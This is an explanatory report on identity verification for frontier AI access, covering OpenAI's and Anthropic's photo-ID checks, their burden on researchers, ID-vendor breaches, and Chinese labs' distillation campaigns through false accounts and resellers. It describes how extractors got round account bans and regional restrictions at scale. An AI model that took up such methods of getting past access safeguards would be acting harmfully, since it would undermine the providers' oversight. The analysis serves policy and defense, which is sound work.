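# Identity Verification and Research Access to Frontier AI Models

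## What identity checks do and what researchers need

Identity verification for AI models means checking that an account belongs to a real, named person or organization, usually with an official document. Companies that sell access to frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time, increasingly ask for it before giving a customer access to their strongest models. It is one part of know your customer (KYC), which also includes assessing a customer's risk and monitoring their activity. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that KYC began in finance as a defense against money laundering and terrorist financing. AI companies use it to try to stop rivals from copying their models and attackers from misusing them. The checks also apply to academics, independent safety researchers and people in countries the companies do not serve, and some of them lose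 access as a result.

According to its *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI may ask an individual for an original, physical, government-issued ID from a country on its list, and sometimes for a selfie, before it opens certain models and features. It does not accept student cards, scans or digital driver's licenses. One person can verify only one account or organization. Staff cannot override a result or explain it further, though a rejected customer keeps whatever access the account already had. OpenAI also states in *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* that it can make no exceptions.

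A solo developer described being locked out of verification in *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a May 2026 post on OpenAI's forum. The developer had submitted a Taiwanese identity card. The card was in Chinese and the account in English, so the system reported a mismatch and locked the verification page. The developer then changed the account name to match a passport, but could no longer submit the passport. This is one person's report, and the person was not a researcher, but a doctoral student with the same card could have had the same problem. Other API users, in a forum thread called *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, refused to verify. One was tired of handing over ID and then learning of a leak. OpenAI cannot tell from the lack of a verified name whether an account's user was unable to pass the check, refused to take it, or is a thief.

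### How customers reach a model

Most people use a frontier model through a chat subscription, on a website or in an app. The provider deals with these users directly and collects a lot of information about them even without checking a passport. An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists name, email address, phone number, payment details, device type and IP address (which can reveal a rough location), along with everything the user types and every answer the model gives.

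Researchers who need thousands of answers usually work through the API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model. The provider can see the customer's account and traffic, but if the customer has users of its own, the provider cannot tell them apart unless the customer labels them. In *Safety best practices*, OpenAI recommends but does not require that developers attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a scrambled version of a username or email address that stays the same for each user and does not reveal the name.

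OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that the company monitors use of the models it rates most capable in hacking for signs of suspicious activity, and may suspend access when the signs pass a threshold. If a customer labels its users, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned. Otherwise, the whole organization may lose access, so one student's experiment could lock out all ten students in a laboratory that shares an account.

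The third route runs through a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from several developers through a service called Bedrock, and AWS holds the customer's account and carries the traffic. It runs the models in accounts that their makers cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. In June 2026, customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the answers for 30 days, with human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Under the current terms in AWS's *Data retention*, Anthropic no longer receives traffic from the Claude Fable models, but AWS keeps it for up to 30 days and may review it. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the traffic that an automated filter has flagged, according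 to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. A model's maker therefore knows far less about a cloud customer than about a chat subscriber, and depends on the cloud company to monitor use.

### Extraction and misuse

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In this reference, extraction means distillation by an outsider against the provider's rules. Just Security reported that three US developers disclosed extraction campaigns in February 2026. An extractor needs a large number of answers, because a single one has almost no value as training data, and collecting that many leaves a pattern. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the signs as heavy traffic on a few subjects, highly repetitive prompts and content suited to training a model.

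Misuse means using a model's answers to do harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve of the safety policies that AI companies publish and found that they concentrate on a few set categories, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A misuser may need only a handful of answers, and each question may look innocent. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine researcher would ask it, and so might somebody who wants a virus to escape the immune system. The wording doesn't show which of them is asking, and the user may lie about their purpose. Wybitul therefore argues for checking credentials, which are harder to fake than a stated purpose.

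Ordinary research can resemble both threats. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of services that resell access to models without permission, used four standard sets of test questions. Two cover advanced mathematics and science, and the other two test whether a model will comply with harmful requests. A provider receiving these questions would see long runs of similar prompts on narrow subjects, some of them asking for dangerous things. The traffic itself would give an automated filter little evidence that the sender is doing research.

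How well a defense works depends on the attacker. A casual offender is one person with perhaps a few accounts. A well-resourced offender, such as a state, a rival laboratory or an organized crime group, has money, people and time. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty controls on the use of AI models against users of low, medium and high capability, with intelligence services and sophisticated criminal networks in the top tier. Thirteen of the controls were rated "adequate" against the least capable users, but only three against the most capable. The table shows five of the twenty.

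| Control | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account identity and request tracing | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate |
| Restriction by country | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate |
| Filtering of outputs | Adequate | Partial | Partial |
| Limits on requests per account | Adequate | Partial | Partial |
| Metering of usage | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |

These are one author's judgments. A second rater re-scored only seven of the controls, and rated their readiness for use rather than how well they hold up under attack. Account identity, as Ansari uses the term, also stops short of full KYC. Still, the direction of the judgments is plausible. Usage metering holds up because counting requests works the same way for every user, though the provider cannot tell from the count what a heavy user intends.

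### Four functions of an identity check

An identity check can exclude named people or places, make each extra account harder to open, keep banned users from returning, and identify a person to trace or prosecute. A company can't tell from a passport what its holder will type, so it still has to monitor users' behavior to detect misuse.

Excluding a named person, such as someone under sanctions, requires an identity document, because anyone can type a false name into a form. A company can begin to exclude places without one, using IP addresses and payment cards. A document also shows which country issued it, and the consultancy Forrester guessed in *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* that blocking developers from certain countries was among OpenAI's motives. But citizenship doesn't reliably show where people live or whom they work for. In a forum thread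 called *Organization Verification Policy*, a user asked whether Russian IDs were eligible. Another replied that OpenAI does not offer its API in Russia, that the verification service nonetheless has a category for Russian internal passports, and that the only way to find out was to try. A Russian chemist working in Germany would have faced the same uncertainty. Anthropic bars Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries as well as customers in China, and only business records can show who owns a company.

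Allowing only one account per identity document, as OpenAI does, makes extra accounts expensive, because someone who wants a hundred verified accounts needs a hundred people with documents. Requiring a phone number, payment card or minimum deposit also makes accounts more expensive, though by less, and doesn't require a document. The one-account rule probably does most against mid-sized operations, because a casual offender needs only one account and can verify it with their own passport, while a state can absorb the expense. Wybitul puts the provider's own cost at under $2 per user, paid once.

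The same one-person rule can make a ban last. Without it, a ban applies only to an account, and its owner can open another. Anthropic describes networks in which a new account replaces each one it closes. Monitoring can help the company recognize a returning offender by habits or shared payment methods, but it has to do this again for each new account. With an identity document on file, the company can refuse the person. However, a ban tied to a passport also prevents a safety tester who was banned in error from starting again under a new email address.

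Wybitul expects ordinary ID checks to help mainly with tracing, by leaving a record that investigators can use and that deters people who know it exists. Monitoring can sometimes trace people without an ID document. Anthropic used request metadata, the technical details that accompany each request, to trace some of the accounts that were copying Claude to specific researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Prosecution also requires a legal name and a court with jurisdiction over that person. An ID document can supply the name, but this may not help if a foreign state protects the offender.

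### Who bears the cost

Academics use frontier models as research tools and also study the models themselves. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* lists biomedical research, the development of treatments and diagnostics, and preparation for public-health emergencies among the uses the company wants to support. Experiments on the models can require many thousands of API requests and access to the same model for months. Academic credentials do not help at the photo-ID stage. OpenAI rejects student cards and company badges, and Anthropic rejects student IDs and employee badges, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. Anthropic has also tightened verification for educational accounts and security research programs, which it counts among the routes that fraudsters exploit most often.

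Independent safety researchers test companies' models for dangerous behavior from the outside, often by red teaming, which means attacking a system to find weaknesses so they can be fixed. They have to send requests that look bad, because they can't find out whether a model will help with an attack without asking it to. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate security research. Many of these researchers have no university or employer to vouch for them, and some publish findings that embarrass the company whose model they test. Giving that company a passport, which it could use to enforce a lasting ban, is riskier for them than for an ordinary subscriber.

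Researchers in under-served regions presumably want models for the same tasks as researchers elsewhere, such as writing code, analyzing data and drafting papers in English. But in a country where a company does not offer its models, even a valid passport may not get them access. Some turn to resellers that sell access without the company's permission. *Real Money, Fake Models* used a statistical test to compare answers from three such services with those of the official models. DeepSeek-Chat's answers differed from the official ones on nearly every combination of service and test set, while the test detected no difference in other comparisons. A scientist who buys access this way may be reporting results about the wrong model and have no way to tell.

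### How many people a check turns away

Suppose a hypothetical provider requires an identity check for all of its 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are malicious. If the check wrongly rejects 2% of the 999,000 legitimate users, 19,980 of them lose access. That is about 20 legitimate users for each malicious account stopped if the check stops every malicious account, about 40 if it stops half, and about 200 if it stops a tenth.

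Whether that is a good bargain depends on the harms on each side. Let *s* be the share of malicious accounts that the check stops, *H* the average harm from one of them, and *C* the average cost to one person it wrongly rejects. The check does more good than harm when

*s* × 1,000 × *H* > 19,980 × *C*,

that is, when *H* is more than about 20/*s* times *C*. An account that would have helped somebody build a biological weapon clears that bar easily. An account that resells a few cheap subscriptions may not. The average also hides a problem, because the offenders a check stops most reliably are the casual ones, and the well-resourced ones who get through may account for much of the harm.

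Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives an actual rejection rate in its instructions for applicants, so outsiders cannot replace the 2% with a measured figure. The rate could well be lower, because Anthropic allows several attempts and reports that most failures disappear when the applicant retakes the photo or uses another ID. It could also be higher for some groups, because failures are more common when a document is in another script or the issuing country is missing from the list. A clear photograph and a live selfie are also harder to take for people who cannot see the screen. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026) uses interviews to study the barriers that blind and low-vision users face in identity verification for US-style government services. A rejection rate would also leave out people who never apply because they fear a leak or lack the papers.

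The balance shifts a great deal if the provider leaves the general model open and checks only those who want a risky capability, such as detailed help with dangerous pathogens. Suppose, again using an invented figure, that 1% of legitimate users ever need it. Then 9,990 people face the check and about 200 fail, but those 200 can still use the rest of the model. If 5% needed it, 999 would fail. Wybitul calculated from Claude usage data that a crude rule requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries. This is the only estimate from real usage, and a share of queries does not translate directly into a share of users.

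Wybitul also argues that a company can add a gate without taking anything away from users where its model already refuses a request. Users who verify get an answer, and those who decline get the same refusal as before. That holds as long as the company does not use the gate to justify refusing more requests. Where the model now answers everybody, a gate restricts access for the virologists and security testers who use the model mainly for the gated capability. Wybitul acknowledges that a gate requiring a certificate that only some countries issue could shut out legitimate researchers elsewhere, and that companies would need to approve them by hand in the meantime.

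A gate of this kind does very little to prevent extraction. The laboratories that Anthropic accused wanted coding, tool use and reasoning, which many paying customers also want. A company that relies on identity checks to stop extraction therefore has to check nearly all its users, which brings it back to something like the 19,980.

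## Photo-ID checks at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic each check only some of their users. OpenAI started in April 2025 with customers who wanted API access to its newest models, and Anthropic started in April 2026 with selected Claude users. Both ask for a physical government ID and sometimes a live selfie, but OpenAI gives people who fail fewer chances to fix the problem.

### OpenAI's organization verification

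An "organization" on OpenAI's platform is an account that pays for API use, even if only one person uses it. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), OpenAI opened advanced models and extra features to organizations that passed a new check. Applicants needed a government ID from a country where OpenAI offers its API, and each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. OpenAI warned that some organizations might not qualify. It publishes only a list of supported countries, so applicants can infer from it that their country is excluded, but not why.

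OpenAI said it introduced the check because "a small minority of developers" deliberately broke its usage policies. It did not respond when asked which threats it had in mind, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a 'first step,' say analysts*. Forrester expected OpenAI to use the names to enforce limits on traffic, protect its models from theft, and find out who had sent a dangerous prompt that got past the safeguards. IT Brew also cited a January 2025 Bloomberg report that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. The timing of the check fits a concern about copying, but OpenAI's stated reason was unsafe use.

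Both analysts IT Brew interviewed regarded the check as a first step. Sean McHale of the consultancy West Monroe saw it as a simple way to track people who use the models for things like disinformation. Avivah Litan of the research firm Gartner called it a "baby step" because criminals can hijack the account of someone who has already passed. Litan also noted that OpenAI was verifying organizations, not individual users. This limits the tracking McHale described, because the ID on file identifies only the person who verified the account.

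At first OpenAI required the check for only some of its models and features. In *Tell HN*, an October 2025 thread on the forum Hacker News, a customer with the username retube reported needing verification for GPT-5 but not for the older GPT-4o. Another user tested GPT-5 and found that it worked without ID unless the answer was streamed, meaning sent piece by piece as the model wrote it. A third said that asking for a summary of the model's reasoning also required verification. If these users were right, an unverified laboratory could still have run a large set of test questions through GPT-5 that month, but a safety researcher who wanted to study how the model reached its answers would have needed photo ID.

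By August 2026, OpenAI had replaced the 90-day rule with one that lets an individual verify only one account or organization, and repeated attempts may lead to a block. Under the old rule, a postdoctoral researcher who had verified one laboratory's account could verify a new employer's three months later. Now a colleague has to do it, and OpenAI describes no way to release an ID from an old account. OpenAI had also added business verification, which some products require instead of an ID check or in addition to it. Applicants supply the organization's legal name, address, official documents and, if asked, a tax or registration number. Some models and programs require a separate review even after an applicant passes.

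### Anthropic's photo-ID and selfie checks

One commenter in retube's thread complained that no other language model provider demanded ID. That changed six months later. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* said Claude users would soon need a passport or driving license to use the service, although Anthropic had confirmed this only for "certain capabilities".

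Anthropic has never listed those capabilities on its help page. Users may be asked to verify their identity when they open one of them, during "routine platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. Anthropic says the checks are meant to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations. In *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, Forrester's analysts expected the company to gain a clearer record of who does what, and some deterrence. They also expected it to lose customers, who could move to a provider that doesn't check identity or run a model on their own machines. Customers who run their own models are the harder problem for preventing misuse, because no provider monitors what they do.

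In June 2026 Anthropic published a new privacy policy, effective July 8, that covers the data these checks produce. CyberInsider's *Anthropic to introduce age and ID checks for Claude users* lists images of the ID, the details printed on it, photographs or video of the user, the result of the check, and a "facial geometry template", measurements that let software compare the selfie with the ID photo. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* limits the changes to its Free, Pro and Max plans, and Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* accordingly described business and API customers as exempt. Those customers may still face checks even though the new policy doesn't cover them, because Anthropic's help page now also has instructions for organizations, which must give a legal name, address and registration number along with the photo ID of the person applying.

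Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic described a much narrower scheme, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (2026). He said the requirement applied to a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company had flagged for possible violations but not banned, and that it gave them a way to appeal. By his description, flagged users who pass the check keep accounts they might otherwise have lost. But safety testers' requests often look like violations, so testers probably make up a larger share of this subset than of all users. The help page also allows for checks on users the company hasn't flagged.

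Shihipar denied any connection with the US government's June order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Techzine reported that the order barred foreign users, and that Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone because it could not immediately tell which users were foreign. The checks began two months before the order, which partly supports the denial. But the withdrawal still gave Anthropic a reason to expand them.

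The two companies' current rules compare as follows.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who may face a check | API organizations that want certain models or features; occasionally other users | Selected Claude users; organizations |
| Accepted documents (physical only) | Passport, driver's license, national or state ID, residence permit, employment authorization card | Passport, driver's license and national or state ID, as common examples |
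| Issuing countries | Those OpenAI supports | "Most countries" |
| Use of one ID | One account or organization | No limit on the help page |
| Holder of the images | No vendor on the help page | Persona Identities |
| Retention | No period on the help page | Anthropic decides; no period on the help page |
| After a failure | No manual override; retry or appeal only where OpenAI offers one | Several attempts, then a help form |

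Anthropic can still ban an account that has passed its check. When the checks began, the company said the reasons could include repeated policy violations, breaches of the terms of service, underage use, and creating an account in an unsupported location. A scientist who opened an account in an unsupported country therefore takes a risk by complying, because the check could draw attention to where the account was created.

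### Who cannot pass

In 2023 the World Bank estimated that about 850 million people, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, had no official proof of identity. They can't pass either company's check. But many are children, and few of the adults are likely to be running experiments on frontier models, so the figure is a poor guide to how many researchers the checks exclude. Researchers are more likely to have the wrong kind of document than to have none.

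OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse digital IDs, even government-issued ones. Both also refuse temporary paper IDs, which excludes people who have lost a wallet and are waiting for a replacement card. OpenAI requires the full name, date of birth and portrait to appear on the same document.

Neither company's instructions mention refugees, who may hold no passport, or one from a government they have fled. OpenAI's help page lists residence permits as accepted ID, which could help refugees and the Russian chemist in Germany whose passport might not qualify. But the page also says an ID must be "issued by your country's government", and a residence permit comes from the host country. OpenAI presumably intends to accept permits, since it lists them, but the wording leaves room for doubt. An asylum seeker with only a paper certificate would probably fail the check. Anthropic does not mention residence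 permits, but they may qualify, since its list gives only common examples and a permit is a physical government ID with a photograph.

OpenAI asks for a device that can take a clear picture, while Anthropic asks for a phone with a camera. In May 2026 Anthropic still accepted a computer's webcam, so someone with a laptop and a basic phone could have passed the check then but may not be able to now.

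Some researchers have the documents and equipment for an ID check but can't safely give their names. Three people who investigated Persona in February 2026 published under online handles, and the company's security director thanked them. A pseudonymous researcher can verify an account without being identified publicly, but the provider and its vendor will know who they are. Anthropic says it will not share identity data with anyone else, except with its fraud-prevention partners and where the law requires it. The legal exception may deter testers who fear a lawsuit or a hostile government.

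Organizations have a smaller version of the problem. In retube's thread, a business owner with an OpenAI account for testing and research asked whose ID the company was supposed to provide, and whether it should be that of "some random employee". Another commenter suggested an officer of the company, as with a contract. A university laboratory has no obvious equivalent of a company officer, and whoever volunteers their ID uses up their one verification.

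### Complaints about failed and refused checks

The best-known complaint about money came from retube, who bought API credits and then learned that using GPT-5 required giving personal data to an outside vendor. The customer refused, asked for a refund, and was told that refunds were against OpenAI's policy, though the credits still worked on GPT-4o. A customer who tried the check and failed would also be left with credits they could use only on models they had not meant to buy. OpenAI could avoid both cases by telling customers about the check before they pay or by refunding unused credits.

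Other customers tried to verify and were rejected. *Organization verification "Identity rejected" after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a first attempt with matching details and no technical trouble. The system reported success, then showed "Identity rejected" and offered no retry. Another forum user, ryanlldridge, mistakenly sent a screen capture instead of a photograph of the physical card. The settings page still showed a "Start" button, but OpenAI had made verification unavailable to the organization. A reply explained that an organization can lose its eligibility after a rejection. At Anthropic, the same mistake would normally use up one of several attempts.

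These posts show that such failures happen and what they are like for the person involved. They can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because people who pass quickly rarely post about it, many who fail don't post either, and nobody outside the companies knows how many people have tried. Most of the posters were developers, so the posts are also weak evidence of how researchers fare.

### The risk of storing passports and faces

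A user can change a stolen password in a minute, but replacing a passport takes weeks, and users can't replace their faces. A thief who has the passport scan, the number, the date of birth and a matching selfie has much of what another company would ask for before opening an account in the victim's name. A pseudonymous researcher could be harmed even if the thief got only their name.

Thieves have already taken documents from companies that handle them for others:

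- In 2025, hackers reached the government IDs of more than 70,000 users of the chat platform Discord, according to Gioino (2026), in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*. Discord confirmed an attack on 5CA, a contractor, and said it affected only people who had written to its support or safety teams.
- Veriff, a verification vendor, confirmed in December 2025 that an intruder had obtained customer data, including images of IDs. CyberInsider's *Verizon-owned brand Total Wireless suffers breach exposing customer data* gives the number of people affected at one of its clients, a US phone company, as 8,583.
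- In September 2026 the vendor IDScan.net confirmed that an intruder may have copied names and ID numbers from its cloud. The widely quoted figure of 153 million driver's licenses comes from the people selling them, and IDScan gave no number, as Smalley (2026) explains in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans*.

A fourth case remains an allegation. Biometric Update's *IDMerit disputes report of 1B records exposed in unsecured ID verification database* covers a claim that one billion records were exposed online, which IDMerit denies.

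Anthropic uses none of these firms. Persona had its own incident in February 2026, and accounts of it differ. Researchers found nearly 2,500 files on an open server that they linked to a US government authorization program. They said the files showed Persona comparing faces with watchlists, running 269 kinds of check, and labeling reports with the codenames of intelligence programs. Some later coverage, including The Next Web's, called the files "Persona data", which could suggest that users' documents had leaked.

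Persona confirmed the exposure and denied that any customer data was involved. Harris (2026), Persona's director of security, explains in *Post-incident review* that the files were source maps, which turn a web page's compressed code back into something a person can read. Every visitor's browser already downloads the compressed code. An engineer had set up the test server on February 4, and Persona shut it down on February 16, 24 minutes after its security team learned of the researchers' post. Harris concedes that the company had no clear rule against publishing source maps on test servers and no automatic scan to catch them. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, told Gioino that clients choose which of the 269 checks to use, and denied any relationship with the data company Palantir or the US immigration agency ICE. This is the company's own account, but the researchers' core finding, which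 Harris accepts, concerned exposed code, and none of these cases involves a confirmed theft of IDs from Persona.

Many users had objected to Persona anyway, because Peter Thiel, a cofounder of Palantir, leads a venture firm that has invested in it. The same firm has invested in Anthropic, according to The Next Web, but a shared investor is not evidence that anyone shares data. The legal risk is more concrete, because an Illinois law lets people sue for $1,000 to $5,000 per violation if a company collects their face measurements without proper consent. Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle a class action under that law.

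In response to such worries, Anthropic says it collects the minimum, trains no models on the data and leaves the images with Persona, where Anthropic staff can view a record to review an appeal without copying it. Leaving the images with Persona addresses the weakness in the Discord case, where the stolen IDs belonged to people who had contacted support, but it also requires Persona to keep the records for some time. For users in Discord's brief trial of Persona, the published retention limit was seven days. Krebs (2026) reports in *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* that six members of Congress wrote to Persona, IDScan and three other vendors on November 23, 2026, to ask how they protect, share and retain data and to urge them to keep less of it.

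OpenAI's help page for API customers offers no comparable assurances. Forum users, including one in *Organization Verification Policy*, identify OpenAI's vendor as Persona, and Gioino lists OpenAI as a Persona client for age verification. OpenAI or its vendor must keep some record of everyone who has passed to enforce the limit of one account per person. A scrambled version of the name, birth date and document number might be enough, without the photographs, but applicants can't tell from the help page which of these the company keeps.

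## The copying of Claude through false accounts

On February 23, 2026, two months before it began asking Claude users for photo ID, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude through false accounts. It said they had made over 16 million exchanges with the model, each roughly one request and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said this violated its terms of service and its regional restrictions, since it does not sell access to Claude in China.

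### The three campaigns

MiniMax made over 13 million of the exchanges, about four fifths of the total, and concentrated on coding and using software tools. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, made over 3.4 million on a wider range of skills, including data analysis, computer vision and operating a computer. DeepSeek made the fewest, at over 150,000. In some, it had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, which produced scores it could use in training. In others, it asked for inoffensive versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its models to steer away from censored topics.

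Anthropic attributed each campaign to a company "with high confidence", based on IP addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure behind the accounts. In some cases, other companies had also seen the same actors on their own platforms. The metadata led to the researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

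None of the evidence Anthropic described came from an identity document. Outsiders can't check the attribution, because Anthropic published its conclusions without the underlying records. No court had examined those records either. Anthropic had announced no lawsuits against the three companies when *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covered the accusation a day after it was made.

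### Tighter checks on students, security researchers and startups

As part of its response, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs, and startups. It did not say how many of the 24,000 accounts came through each of these routes or what applicants now have to prove.

Fraudsters presumably like these routes because they offer cheaper access or looser limits than an ordinary account. The routes also serve people with little paperwork. A startup founded last month has no tax history, an independent security tester may have no employer, and a student at a small college may have an email address that the company doesn't recognize. A large business with a signed contract probably didn't notice the change.

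A stricter check also harms an honest applicant more than it harms a fraudulent network. If a network applies for 1,000 accounts and the check rejects 300, the network still has 700. A doctoral student who fails the check has no account, and one who passes after a month may have missed a conference deadline.

Anthropic also built tools to detect requests that draw out a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before giving an answer. Extractors want this reasoning as training data, but safety researchers also want it because it may show whether a model is planning something it doesn't mention in its answer. A researcher who passes the identity check could therefore still trigger these tools.

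### Larger numbers from June to September

The White House issued a memo on distillation in April. In a June letter, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). These figures became public through press reports of the letter.

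Three months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February. The table shows its figures beside the earlier ones. The daily averages are the September totals divided by the number of days.

| Laboratory | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September | Period of the September count | Average per day |
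|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | | |
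| SenseTime | None | No figure | | |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor measure of who extracted most. DeepSeek's total is less than a tenth of Alibaba's, but its daily rate was about half of Alibaba's.

The two Alibaba figures are also hard to reconcile. Even if all the exchanges in the June letter took place in May and June, the September count includes over 120 million more. At its peak rate of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, Alibaba could have added that many in about six weeks. Anthropic may also have found older traffic that it had missed in June. It did not explain the difference, which could reflect a growing campaign or better detection of one that was already large.

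Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showing those customers Claude's answers. Over ten days, Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests this way, and it kept at least some of the exchanges for training. The customers included an engineer at a Chinese state-owned enterprise who revealed live passwords. A researcher who tested Kimi during those ten days might have been measuring Claude instead.

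### The US agencies' advisory

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting data from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. All of these companies except StepFun also appear in Anthropic's September disclosure. The agencies did not name Xiaomi or SenseTime.

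The advisory gives Anthropic's account some support, since it also covers other companies' models. But the agencies did not say how much of their information came from the AI companies, and some of the details look wrong. They listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, after that period and months after R1 came out. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download, so copying it does not require a false account.

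The agencies also called distillation the core of these companies' AI development, "not merely a supplement", but neither they nor Anthropic measured how much the companies rely on it. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), the disclosures also do not quantify how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole.

The agencies recommended that US AI companies take three immediate actions: detect suspicious activity, alter the responses that suspected extractors receive, and share intelligence with one another. Identity checks are not on the list, though they could help with detection by linking accounts that share a document, and with intelligence sharing by giving companies a name to pass on. But the recommended signs of extraction are all behavioral, including heavy use for the price of a subscription, new accounts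 that immediately use as much as they can, and traffic on the scale of a large business.

A student who opens an account to run 20,000 test questions overnight would show the second of these signs. With good detection, a person would look at the questions, recognize a published test set and leave the account alone, but a crude threshold would cut off the student's access at the start of the experiment. If providers share intelligence, a laboratory that one of them wrongly flags might also lose access at several others and never learn why.

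Altered responses could do more damage to research than refusals, which would at least be visible in the data. The agencies want the changes to be subtle, so that extractors get less value from the data without noticing. A researcher whom a company suspects by mistake wouldn't notice either, and might publish the altered answers as the model's real behavior.

Anthropic had already faced this problem. In June 2026 it apologized for putting invisible safeguards into Claude Fable 5, in a statement reproduced by the developer Willison (2026). It had made them invisible because users can probe visible safeguards for weaknesses, and because invisible ones could be narrower and produce few false alarms. It concluded that this "was the wrong tradeoff" and began visibly passing flagged requests to an older model. Three months later, the agencies gave the opposite advice.

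Anthropic also shows everyone a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes a test by Anthropic in which a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, while one trained on the summaries scored 71.8%. The summaries are less useful as training data, but a model that scores 71.8% may still be worth having. Honest researchers who study how Claude reasons also lose access to the full text.

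### The resale market

The companies Anthropic accused got much of their access through unofficial resellers, which have many other customers. Markovic (2026) reports in *80,000 relay servers help users in China* that the security company Team Cymru scanned the internet for the servers these resellers use. It confirmed 10,867 in eight days and later counted more than 80,000, though one reseller may run many servers. In one group of 304 servers, the researchers saw connections from over 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong.

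Team Cymru could not read the requests, so it could not tell whether any of the traffic was distillation. Seventeen servers sent about 81 gigabytes directly to Anthropic in eight days and received 1.4 gigabytes back. The researchers suggested that this could come from large-scale automated querying. It could also come from ordinary programming tools, which may send a model many files and get back a few changed lines.

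Sellers operate openly. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT. The newsletter ChinaTalk reports prices as low as 10% of the official rate. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reports that the customers include professors, students, programmers, hobbyists and smaller resellers.

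ChinaTalk argues that Anthropic misread this market as something a few laboratories designed for extraction. It sees the laboratories as a small part of a much larger trade that serves Chinese developers who have no official way to buy Claude. The range of customers Lawfare lists supports this. Anthropic itself reported in February that one network of more than 20,000 accounts mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers.

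But the two groups are harder to separate than ChinaTalk's argument implies. Anthropic's September disclosure describes resellers that save their customers' exchanges with Claude and sell them to AI laboratories. SenseTime bought such data, and MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect it. A professor who buys cheap access to translate a paper may therefore be supplying training data without knowing it. Anthropic would see nothing unusual in the professor's requests, which are ordinary translation work.

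### What a false identity costs

An identity check makes extraction more expensive if every false account needs its own identity. How much more depends on the price of an identity and on how many exchanges the account makes before the company bans it:

cost per exchange = price of one identity ÷ exchanges before the ban.

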